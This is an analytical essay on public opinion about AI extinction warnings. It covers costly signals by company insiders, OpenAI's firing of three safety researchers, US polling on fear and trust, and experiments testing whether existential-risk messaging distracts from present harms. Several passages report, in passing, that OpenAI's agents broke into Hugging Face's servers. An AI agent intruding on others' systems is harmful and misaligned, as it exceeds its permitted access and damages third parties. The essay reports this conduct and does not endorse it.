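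Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks warned the public while still working for Anthropic. They risked annoying their employer, but Amodei soon said that he mostly agreed with Coxon, so the risk may have been small. It may be larger in other cases, since about a quarter of the insiders who had signed *Pacing the Frontier* by late July did so anonymously. *What could be more topical on the EAF* summarises an allegation that Anthropic once put concealed clauses into severance agreements to stop departing staff from criticising it, and dropped the practice only after the public condemned OpenAI for something similar. Such clauses would prevent much criticism, though they would make any that still emerged more convincing.

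Companies can send costly signals too. OpenAI said that its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" and used a meaningful amount of computing power. That is better evidence of sincerity than an essay, though a company that had just broken into another firm's servers might do the same to limit its legal exposure. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) says that outsiders may struggle to judge whether a company has kept a technically complex promise, and suggests looking at acts such as allowing audits. Allowing audits is a stronger signal if the auditors can publish what they find, because a company with something to hide would have more to lose.

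OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers raised doubts about how much it welcomed scrutiny. On 9 October 2026, about four weeks after Altman promised to admit outside evaluators, the company announced that it had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". OpenAI said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

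The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which had investigated the Hugging Face attack. He said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

If OpenAI's account is right, the episode is little evidence of whether its executives mean their warnings, because even a company that cares about safety has secrets to protect. If the researchers are right, OpenAI punished people for doing what its chief executive had just endorsed, and observers should trust his statements less. We can't tell from the public accounts which side is right. They could both be partly true if the researchers broke a rule and managers enforced it more strictly because of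 whom the researchers were talking to.

OpenAI's dismissal of the three researchers also fits the theory of costly signals poorly, because they, unlike Coxon, did not choose to give up their jobs. The dismissals are evidence of sincerity only to the extent that the researchers knew the risk and spoke to METR anyway. The risk is now much clearer to their remaining colleagues, so a warning from one of them would deserve more weight than it did before October, but fewer of them may be willing to give one.

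## What polls show about public fear and trust

About half of Americans think that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe their own warnings, and 26% think the warnings are marketing. Public First, a London polling firm, surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). The survey began the day after Dario Amodei called for a slower pace. In the poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity.

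Polls about AI measure four things that headlines often merge: how worried people are (concern), how probable they think a disaster is (likelihood), how high they rank AI among the country's problems (priority), and whether they believe the person warning them (trust). A nervous flyer can be very concerned about a crash while knowing it is unlikely, and a voter can think extinction from AI is likely but still choose a candidate based on food prices.

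### Concern, likelihood and priority

Polls record the most public fear when the question is about concern. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 38% of Americans were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, while 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. The combined 73% is weak evidence of how likely people think extinction is. Yoshua Bengio, who considers even a 1% chance of extinction unacceptable, could answer "very concerned" without expecting it to happen.

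The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, and 27% said it was likely that AI would cause human extinction (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction was likely but did not put AI in their top two.

These figures imply that only about 2% of voters both expected extinction and made AI a priority, or roughly one in 14 of those who thought extinction likely. Among everyone else, about one in 18 put AI in their top two issues. Rounding makes both fractions approximate, but expecting AI to end humanity seems to have had very little effect on whether a voter treated it as a leading political issue. Some may have thought the danger was decades away, or that no politician could do much about it.

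A poll of 2,140 adults by the polling centre AP-NORC between 24 and 28 September gave a very different impression of AI's importance. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But respondents rated each goal separately, so they could call every goal very important, whereas The Argument's voters could make only two selections.

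Agenda-setting research is mainly about which issues people give priority. If the television coverage in September put AI on the public's agenda in McCombs and Shaw's sense, more people should now name it among the country's main issues. Repeating The Argument's question would test that much better than another poll about how concerned people are.

### How wording changes the answer

The share of Americans who see AI as a threat to humanity's existence ranges from 17% to 73%, depending on the question and which answers one combines. One of the lower figures comes from a YouGov poll for *The Economist*, conducted from 29 May to 1 June. It asked whether people agreed with a statement adapted from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom it did not name.

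| Answer | Share | Poll in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% | Quinnipiac University Poll, September |
| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% | Politico, September |
| A significant risk, or almost certain | 37% | Politico, September |
| Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% | The Argument, May–June |
| If anybody builds superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die | 22% | YouGov, May–June |
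| Almost certain that AI destroys humanity | 17% | Politico, September |

Three of the six figures come from a single question in Politico's poll, so differences in timing cannot explain the whole range. The 63% includes the 26% who chose "moderate", a word that one person might use for a 5% chance and another for 40%. Without them, the figure falls to about 37%. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that 22% saw a very small risk or none. "Terrified" is a strong word here, since the most common single answer was a moderate risk.

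Yudkowsky's claim is unusually hard to agree with because it allows no exceptions. Even someone who thinks superintelligence has a one in three chance of killing everyone should disagree with it. Half of YouGov's respondents disagreed, and 28% took neither side.

The wording of a poll can also suggest fears to the people answering it. Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) asked whether AI could be used dangerously in the next few years, and gave biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and blackmail as examples. It found that 63% said yes, the same figure as in Politico's poll a year later. But someone can easily agree that criminals could use AI for blackmail without thinking that it might destroy humanity. Demand Progress is an advocacy group, and its examples made it hard to answer "no".

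Leaving out a middle option also has a large effect. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on research with Bentley University, reports that 39% of Americans think AI does more harm than good, 9% think it does more good, and 52% think it does equal amounts of both. Quinnipiac, which asked about people's day-to-day lives and reported no middle category, found that 53% expected more harm and 34% more good. Many of the people who chose a side in Quinnipiac's poll would probably have chosen the middle option in Gallup's.

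Support for a pause depends just as much on the alternatives a poll offers. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults published by the Future of Life Institute, asked people how much they supported each of several approaches. Just under two-thirds backed an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. Politico's poll asked people to choose between two positions, and 48% said AI was already "good enough" and development should pause, while 31% wanted it to continue because of the benefits. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, while 47% chose to slow down.

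Many people who would rather pause AI development than carry on evidently prefer a slowdown to either. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, also concluded that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. An advocate of a pause who cites nearly two-thirds and an opponent who cites 30% may both be quoting their polls correctly.

Safety rules get more consistent support. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% opposed it. This is a fairly strong test of support because the question mentions a drawback. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) adds that 81% considered safety more important than staying at the forefront of AI innovation, while 14% put innovation first. Neither question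 mentioned higher prices or a Chinese lead in AI, which opponents would surely bring up in a debate.

In *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), the consultancy Engagious tested messages for six AI policies, including incident reports and a "kill switch" for emergencies. Respondents supported the policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks, so the 86% should not be read as a measure of fear of extinction. Independent testing is easy to support because people already expect it of cars and medicines.

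### Did the September warnings change opinion?

Politico's 63% reflects opinion in mid-September, but it cannot show whether Jacob Coxon, Amodei or anyone else had persuaded people, because they may already have held the same views. Showing a change would require at least an earlier poll that asked a comparable sample the same question.

Asking the same question twice may still not show whether a warning changed public opinion, because other events in between may also have changed it. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and all summer people argued over data centres and jobs. Comparing Americans who had heard of Coxon with those who hadn't would not solve this either, because people who follow AI news may have been more worried to begin with. An experiment avoids both problems by randomly choosing who sees a warning.

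The best available comparison is Quinnipiac's question about whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, released in March 2026, surveyed 1,397 adults by telephone.

| Quinnipiac poll | More harm | More good | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 44% | 38% | 18% |
| March 2026 | 55% | 34% | 11% |
| September 2026 | 53% | 34% | 13% |

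The large change came before the September warnings. Between March and September, the share expecting more harm fell by two points, which is well within sampling error. The March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points. If September's was similar, the margin on the difference is about 4.7 points, so the true change could plausibly be anything from a fall of nearly seven points to a rise of nearly three. A big jump in pessimism is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible.

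This is also a crude measure for judging a warning about extinction. Someone could be newly frightened of superintelligence arriving in 2030 and still expect AI to help with their shopping this week. A repeated question on human survival would be much better, but the March release reports none, so there is no earlier figure to compare with the 73%.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* does track the relevant fear, that AI will end humanity. In 2023, this fear was about as common among liberals (42%) as among conservatives (45%). By 2026, it had risen to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives (44%). The 19-point rise among liberals is too large to attribute to chance in samples of ordinary size, but it took place over three years, and the two endpoints don't link it to September.

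Gallup found that 40% of Americans thought AI did more harm than good in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. Comparing only 2023 with 2026 would miss both the drop and the rise that followed.

By contrast, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI* reports that the share of people who say AI makes them worried has fallen over three years, though it is still around four in ten. This need not contradict YouGov, because people can get used to a technology they use every day while becoming more afraid of what its successors might do.

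The belief that AI is moving too fast was common before Coxon resigned. *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (Pew Research Center, 2026) found that 63% of Americans held this view in February. YouGov found 71% in early May and 65% about three weeks later, using slightly different questions. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that AP-NORC's figure in late September was 64%. These results should not be read as a trend, because the wording varied and YouGov's results alone differed by six points within a month. But a majority already held this view in February, so the warnings cannot have created it.

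On this evidence, the public was already uneasy when the warnings came, and there is no sign that they made it much more so. The evidence is thin enough that a real increase in fear of extinction could have gone unnoticed. The Annenberg Public Policy Center is well placed to improve it, because its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put a core set of questions to about 1,300 adults in February and March and again in June and July. Repeating those questions now would provide two readings from before Coxon's resignation and one from after it.

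### Differences by party and country

Democrats are more worried about AI than Republicans, but the size of the gap depends on the question. In Politico's poll, 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters thought AI posed at least a moderate risk to humanity, compared with 60% of Donald Trump's. In each group, 17% thought AI was almost certain to destroy humanity. The groups differed more over whether to pause AI development. Harris voters preferred a pause to continued development by 58% to 28%, and Trump voters by 44% to 40%.

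In Quinnipiac's March poll, which asked about AI in general, much of the difference between Democrats and Republicans was in how strongly they were concerned. Among Democrats, 89% were at least somewhat concerned and 49% were *very* concerned, compared with 78% and 28% of Republicans.

The parties may have moved further apart in September. In YouGov's poll from late May, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. Four months later, AP-NORC found 76% and 54%. President Trump had dismissed the extinction warnings in between, and Republicans may have followed him. The two pollsters used different questions and samples, so the comparison is only a reason to look for a better test. YouGov's long series makes Trump's influence a plausible explanation, because liberals and conservatives were almost equally concerned in 2023, when no president had made an issue of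 it.

Even so, two-thirds of adults in the AP-NORC poll disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, and 31% approved. The Democrats had hardly benefited, with 23% of adults trusting them more on AI, 21% trusting the Republicans more, and 39% trusting neither. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party would do better. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah frustrated by Trump's opposition to regulation, told Ortutay and Sanders that she did not expect the Democrats to do better.

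There is more agreement on what the government should aim for. Labow reports that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans wanted it to prioritise human control of AI, innovation and protection for workers. Republicans cared more about competing with China, and Democrats more about the environment. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that majorities across the political spectrum thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. A politician who proposed safety tests would therefore have potential supporters in both parties, although few of them might base their vote on the issue.

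All of these polls surveyed Americans, so they are a poor basis for claims about what people worldwide fear, and opinion elsewhere may be quite different. Piper and Pearman's study of news coverage found that North American articles about AI were more often negative than articles from China, India or the Middle East. If coverage influences concern, people in those regions may be less afraid, but editors there could also be writing for audiences that already like the technology. The American results matter most for US policy, because the US government has the most direct power over OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

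### People, machines and jobs

Americans are more afraid of people misusing AI than of AI acting on its own. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents, even though OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face only about two months earlier.

Respondents had to choose one, so the 52% includes people who fear both. CBS News found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. People who fear misuse more have not necessarily rejected the extinction warnings, since misuse is one of the routes to extinction that experts usually describe.

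More Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs than think it likely to cause human extinction. Gallup found that 79% expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. Quinnipiac's figure in March was 70%, up from 56% eleven months earlier. In a poll of voters by The Argument, 27% thought extinction likely. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, voters asked which worries them more, economic disruption or AI falling out of human control, lean towards economic disruption.

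People are less gloomy about their own work. Only 30% of employed Americans told Quinnipiac they were concerned that AI might make their jobs obsolete, up from 21% a year before. YouGov found the same contrast with more general questions. People were about evenly divided on whether AI would affect them personally for better or worse (37% to 35%), but far more expected it to hurt the economy than to help it (41% to 17%).

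Some people connect the fear of losing their jobs to AI with the fear of AI killing people. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He then brought up *The Terminator*, in which robots come back and kill everybody, and said people relate to it.

The distraction hypothesis predicts that talk of extinction will draw concern away from problems like Theusch's job. Polls so far give it little support. Concern about jobs rose sharply between 2025 and 2026, while AI developers kept warning about catastrophe. After the September warnings, roughly eight in ten Americans wanted the government to protect workers, and about as many wanted it to keep AI under human control. Polls cannot rule out that concern about jobs would have risen even faster without the warnings, but the public does not seem to worry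 less about jobs when it worries more about catastrophe.

### Trust in the companies and use of their products

Americans have very little trust in the leaders of AI companies. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 45% had none, 29% had little, and 3% trusted them a lot. In May, CBS News (2026) asked why AI companies encourage people to use AI. Seventy-eight percent said the companies wanted more power, and the same share said they wanted to replace human workers, but 71% said they were trying to bring about scientific and medical advances. People seem to regard the companies as self-interested and capable of doing good.

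This distrust makes it more surprising that about half of Americans think AI leaders believe their own warnings. If the Quinnipiac and Politico polls are both accurate, at least 24% of Americans distrust AI leaders but think their warnings are sincere, because the 74% who distrust them and the 50% who think they are sincere add up to 124%. One explanation is that a warning about one's own product appears to harm the speaker, and people often find such statements more believable for that reason, even from someone they distrust.

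People can believe that executives are sincere without believing that they are right, and some evidently fear AI without relying on executives' warnings. In Politico's poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk to humanity, while about half thought the leaders' warnings were genuine. So at least an eighth of the public saw that risk without saying the warnings were genuine.

Messengers other than AI developers start with more public trust. When Bryson Gillette asked people whom they trusted for guidance on AI safety, AI researchers at universities ranked highest. People also trusted international bodies, researchers at nonprofits and independent technology journalists, but one in five trusted nobody. This suggests that Bengio is a better messenger than Sam Altman, though expert authority has limits. Engagious found that its own case for worrying about catastrophic risks, which relied on others'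 warnings, did not persuade respondents.

Many people use AI despite low trust in it. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 72% of adults had used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024, and 27% used AI every day. According to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), daily AI use for personal activities rose from 14% to 21% of adults between April and November 2025, while the share who never used it fell from 51% to 38%. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 51% had used AI to research something they were curious about, but only 21% thought they could trust its information most or almost all of the time.

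People can sensibly use an unreliable tool for tasks where mistakes do little harm, such as suggesting recipes. The Rutgers survey found that fewer than one in ten people would let AI make the final decision, without human supervision, on matters such as hiring, loans, parole or priority for a medical procedure. Around half said AI should have no part in those decisions. Katherine Ognyanova, who co-wrote the report, adds that people adopt AI partly because others expect them to, which is unrelated to trust.

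Heavy use of AI also does little to show that people don't mean what they say about extinction. A person who cancels a chatbot subscription loses something useful and barely changes the risk to humanity. AI companies similarly justify continuing to build AI by saying that stopping alone would achieve little, but that argument is far more convincing from one customer among hundreds of millions than from one of a handful of leading developers.

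Young adults are the clearest example of people who use AI but distrust it. Gallup found that familiarity with AI had grown in every age group, but the share of 18- to 29-year-olds who thought it did more harm than good rose from 36% to 47% in a year. The share of this age group who had at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20%. Young adults also became much more likely to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, and that expectation, rather than fear of extinction, could explain much of the change.

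Knowing more about AI does not reliably calm people either. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 50% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who knew hardly anything. The first group was also far more likely to be excited about AI, by 44% to 12%. Because self-assessment is a doubtful measure, Bryson Gillette tested people on what AI systems can already do. Among high scorers, 79% considered possible human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low scorers. But people who described themselves as advanced or expert users tended to share the low scorers' more relaxed views. Companies may therefore be unable to count on public fear fading as people become familiar with their products.

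## What experiments show about the effect of warnings

Warnings about extinction make people somewhat more likely to think that AI could cause it. In the largest experiments, these warnings did not consistently reduce concern about the harms AI already causes. Researchers have mostly varied the message and not the speaker, so it is still unclear how much it matters that a warning comes from someone who builds AI.

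### Why researchers assign warnings at random

People who noticed Jacob Coxon's warning may have been more worried about AI beforehand than people who didn't, so comparing the two groups can badly mislead a pollster. Suppose that 60% of people who follow AI news already fear extinction, compared with 30% of everyone else, and that only the first group sees the warning. Even if the warning changes nobody's mind, the poll will find that people who saw it are twice as likely to fear extinction.

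An experimenter avoids this by deciding at random who reads the warning. The groups then contain a similar mix of news followers, optimists and science-fiction fans, and are also alike in ways nobody thought to measure. They can still differ slightly by chance, but statisticians can calculate how large such differences are likely to be. If the groups' answers differ by much more than that, the warning is the likely cause.

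Even experiments with random assignment can be unrealistic. Participants read carefully because a researcher pays them to, whereas most people scroll past a headline. Nearly everyone has also heard some warning about AI by now, so a new experiment measures the effect of hearing another.

### The distraction hypothesis, step by step

For talk of extinction to draw concern away from present harms, each of these claims has to be true:

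1. People and institutions have limited attention for the dangers of AI.
2. Stories about extinction take attention that present harms would otherwise get.
3. As a result, people worry less about present harms, and lawmakers do less about them.

*Big bang, low bar* quotes a well-known 2023 appeal by the editors of *Nature* to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports the view of Britain's House of Lords that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

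The second claim is causal, which makes it hard to establish from events. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers the charge that talk of extinction increased hype and investment in AI. Its simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the faster development that followed made more people worry about extinction. It also questions the assumption that extra investment would necessarily distract from current harms.

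The first claim is doubtful for individuals, because a new worry can add to an old one instead of replacing it. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues this, citing the experiments that tested the distraction hypothesis directly.

### Hoes and Gilardi's three experiments

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, *PNAS*, 2025) tested the hypothesis on 10,800 people. Study 1 recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, Study 2 recruited 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and Study 3 recruited 4,800 Americans in June. All came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and nobody could take part twice. The samples were balanced for gender and political ideology.

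Participants in three of the four groups saw five headlines, each with a short opening text. One group read only about existential risks, a second only about immediate risks, and the third only about AI's benefits. The control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in writing style would not affect the answers.

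They then asked about existential risks and about immediate ones, such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. The outcomes that matter most here are:

- *capability*, or how likely participants thought it was that AI would cause or be capable of causing a harm
- *likelihood*, or how probable they thought the harm was within ten years
- *impact*, or how significant the harm would be if it happened

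In Study 1, Hoes and Gilardi asked only about capability. They then realised that the question might mix up likelihood and impact, so they asked about those separately in Study 2 and about all three in Study 3.

The table shows the effect of the existential-risk headlines. A P value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Testing that many is likely to produce some false positives, so the P values here are corrected for multiple tests.

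| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
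| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines had a modest effect in the direction their writers presumably hoped for. The rise of 0.28 is about 7% of the range of a five-point scale. If anything, people who read about existential risk also became slightly more inclined to think AI could cause immediate harm, the opposite of what the distraction hypothesis predicts.

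The only result that favours the distraction hypothesis is the drop of 0.42 in Study 2, which narrowly missed statistical significance after the correction. Participants who had read about catastrophe thought that present harms would matter less if they happened. Distraction could plausibly work this way, since a biased hiring tool can seem minor compared with the end of the world. But the effect did not reappear in Study 3, which had more participants and asked each of them to rate every statement instead of one chosen at random. The published figures imply that the true effect in Study 3 was probably between −0.2 and +0.4, a range that excludes a drop as large as the one in Study 2 but includes a small one.

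Participants in Study 3 also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. Strangely, they rated the impact of the two about equally, although they were asked to assume the harm had happened. Some people may have been unwilling to give a high score to an event they found far-fetched, or may have given high scores to everything. In either case, the impact scale seems to distinguish poorly between harms of different severity.

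A larger limitation is that participants, like the respondents in AP-NORC's poll, rated each risk separately and never had to put one ahead of another. Ratings cannot show whether a warning would lead more people to put extinction first when they must choose, as with a vote or a donation. Hoes and Gilardi did collect rankings and ask about a petition in the earlier studies, but the test of distraction in their article uses the ratings.

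Hoes summarized the findings carefully in a University of Zurich announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. She had called existential risk "sci-fi doom" on X, so she probably did not design the experiments to protect the people who warn of it.

### Crowding out in newsrooms and legislatures

Critics can accept these findings and still argue that the crowding out happens in institutions rather than in individuals. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the result counts against a simple version of distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention. It cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential agendas for governing AI can make well-documented harms less visible.

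Institutions have limited time and staff, and these limits do not apply to a reader's worries. A committee that spends its only free afternoon on superintelligence cannot spend it on deepfakes, even if its members remain just as concerned about deepfakes. But fear of extinction might also persuade a government to set up an agency with the staff to deal with deepfakes too. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* accepts that executives could distract from current harms by resisting regulation while recommending that companies regulate themselves. It says that talk of extinction could also distract from those harms to some extent if it was very abstract, dealt only with systems that do not exist, and explicitly played down current harms.

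News coverage up to late 2024 gave little sign of crowding out, but that evidence was not experimental. Researchers could test the idea more directly by randomly assigning legislative staff to a briefing on extinction or a neutral one, then asking each person to propose topics for three hearings. If the group briefed on extinction left out privacy or discrimination more often, that would support the critics' version of the hypothesis.

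### The Harvard event

A speaker at a live event can make a much fuller case than five headlines can. Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026 for *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

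Both surveys asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that companies went ahead largely unimpeded. Of about 180 people present, 89 answered both times. Their median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

The rise in the median overstates how far most people moved. Participants chose from seven ranges, and the median went from the 40–60% range to the next one up. Kestin and Soares recorded these ranges as 50% and 70%. A few people near the middle can cause such a jump by changing their answers. The average rose by only about six percentage points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 participants, 54 did not change their answer, 29 moved up and six moved down.

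| Knowledge of the subject before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers moved the most, as expected of people hearing an argument for the first time. The 20% of experts who moved down were only two people, so their change means very little. Experts may be harder to move because they already have specific objections. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), one AI expert complained that the reading on AI risk relied on the same kind of extrapolation from computer power that the futurist Ray Kurzweil used in his books.

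Kestin and Soares waited until after the event to ask people how much they had known before it. People whose minds had just changed might have rated their earlier knowledge lower as a result, which would exaggerate the pattern in the table.

The audience had also chosen to attend an event about a book with an alarming title. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and their median estimate of that risk was 50%, compared with the 5% that AI researchers gave in a 2023 survey. The study therefore measured the event's effect on people who wanted to attend it. People who would never go to such a talk might be harder to persuade, or they might change their views more because fewer of them had heard the argument.

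The survey had no control group, but this matters less than it would in a study lasting months, since little else was likely to change people's minds within about an hour. The more serious worry is that people who had just listened to Soares, and remembered their earlier answers, felt they ought to raise them. The survey was anonymous, which helps, but Soares was one of its authors and it measured his own persuasiveness. A simple improvement would be to have a randomly chosen half of the audience answer before the talk and the other half after it, so that nobody would have an earlier answer to revise.

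### Reading and watching warnings

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, a 2026 experiment, gave some participants a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles on catastrophic risks and other major harms. The researchers compared the views of 97 readers who passed a comprehension test before and after they read the packet. The experiment received funding from the US National Science Foundation and the South Korean government.

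The clearest change was in readers' views of AI's effect on society, which became less positive. Readers also became less confident that testing can make AI safe. The data fitted a change in views of AI's effect on society about 147,000 times better than no change, and a change in views of safety testing 37 times better. These ratios, called Bayes factors, measure the strength of the evidence.

The data fitted no change in views on whether AI would replace human workers seven times better than they fitted a change. This is mildly reassuring about the distraction hypothesis, though the questions were more about whether AI would equal doctors and teachers, and whether people would prefer it to them, than about how worried respondents were about jobs. The result on losing control of AI was inconclusive, even though the packet was about catastrophic danger.

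The evidence on safety testing is weaker than a factor of 37 suggests. The surveys before and after the reading used different questions about testing, always in the same order, so the later questions, rather than the reading, may have produced the more doubtful answers. Another 718 participants read neutral articles and answered the same surveys. Comparing their changes with those of the Doomsday readers would deal with this problem, and the researchers have published the data needed.

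The experiment with those 718 readers tested whether describing AI in human terms, for instance as something that thinks and makes decisions, affects people's views. It made little or no difference, so someone who wants to warn the public can probably avoid such language without weakening the warning much.

An older test found a change similar in size to Harvard's. Otto (2023), in *Paper Summary*, describes research by the Existential Risk Observatory, an advocacy group that wants the public to know more about existential risks. The Observatory showed ten articles and videos to ten groups of 50 people in the United States and the Netherlands. Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. The Observatory also counted how many people's awareness had risen, but it treated a fall as "no effect", so ordinary fluctuations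 in people's answers could only make the materials look more effective.

### Who gives the warning

The ten items included a video of Elon Musk and two items about the physicist Stephen Hawking. A CNN video with Hawking's name in the title did especially well, and one reader of Otto's summary suggested that this was because of Hawking's reputation as a genius. Another reader replied that most of the video was an interview with James Barrat, a documentary filmmaker, and that an article mostly about Hawking had done no better than the other items. The speaker, argument and format all differed from item to item, so nobody could tell which mattered.

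Psychologists have studied speakers more carefully in other fields. Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion* describes a 1966 experiment by Elaine Walster and colleagues in which a criminal who argued for stronger law enforcement was very persuasive. He had nothing to gain from stronger law enforcement, so listeners had less reason to suspect him of self-interest.

Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken (1978) developed the explanation that listeners consider why a speaker is taking a position, and treat it as weaker evidence about the world if they can explain it by the speaker's background or audience. In their experiment, a speech in favour of protecting the environment was more convincing when people had expected the speaker to side with business. Eagly and her colleagues distinguished knowledge bias, where a speaker may have a distorted view of the facts, from reporting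 bias, where a speaker may be unwilling to report them honestly.

People can suspect an AI executive of both reporting bias and knowledge bias, because executives have shares to sell and work among people who share their fears. Coxon's resignation and lost shares make reporting bias less likely, but they don't reduce the risk of knowledge bias, since he formed his views while working among such people. Geoffrey Hinton may be less open to either suspicion, though he worked at Google for years.

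Whether an executive's warning counts as a statement against interest depends on what the listener already believes. Someone who thinks fear drives customers away will see the warning as bad for business and therefore credible. The roughly one in four Americans who regard such warnings as marketing would expect executives to give them, so another one should not impress them much.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in the summer of 2026 in which people responded to messages as they heard them. An argument that relied on warnings from Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei was fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. In a second round in August, the consultancy replaced the warnings with an account of how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, which most participants had not heard of. Many were horrified,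 and catastrophic risks no longer seemed implausible to them.

This suggests that an incident can persuade people whom an executive cannot. It is far from proof, because Engagious also changed other parts of the script, including adding an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction. The summary mentions no random assignment and names no client, though Engagious was clearly trying to find a convincing case for safety rules.

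Two other surveys did not compare responses to the same statements with and without the speaker's name, so they cannot show whether the name helped. Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) gave respondents Musk's warning with his name attached. Many took it seriously, but most did not trust him to manage the risk. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* removed the names from statements by Altman, the investor Marc Andreessen, David Sacks, Senator Josh Hawley and Pope Leo XIV. Voters agreed most with the Pope's words and next with Hawley's, but the names might have changed that order.

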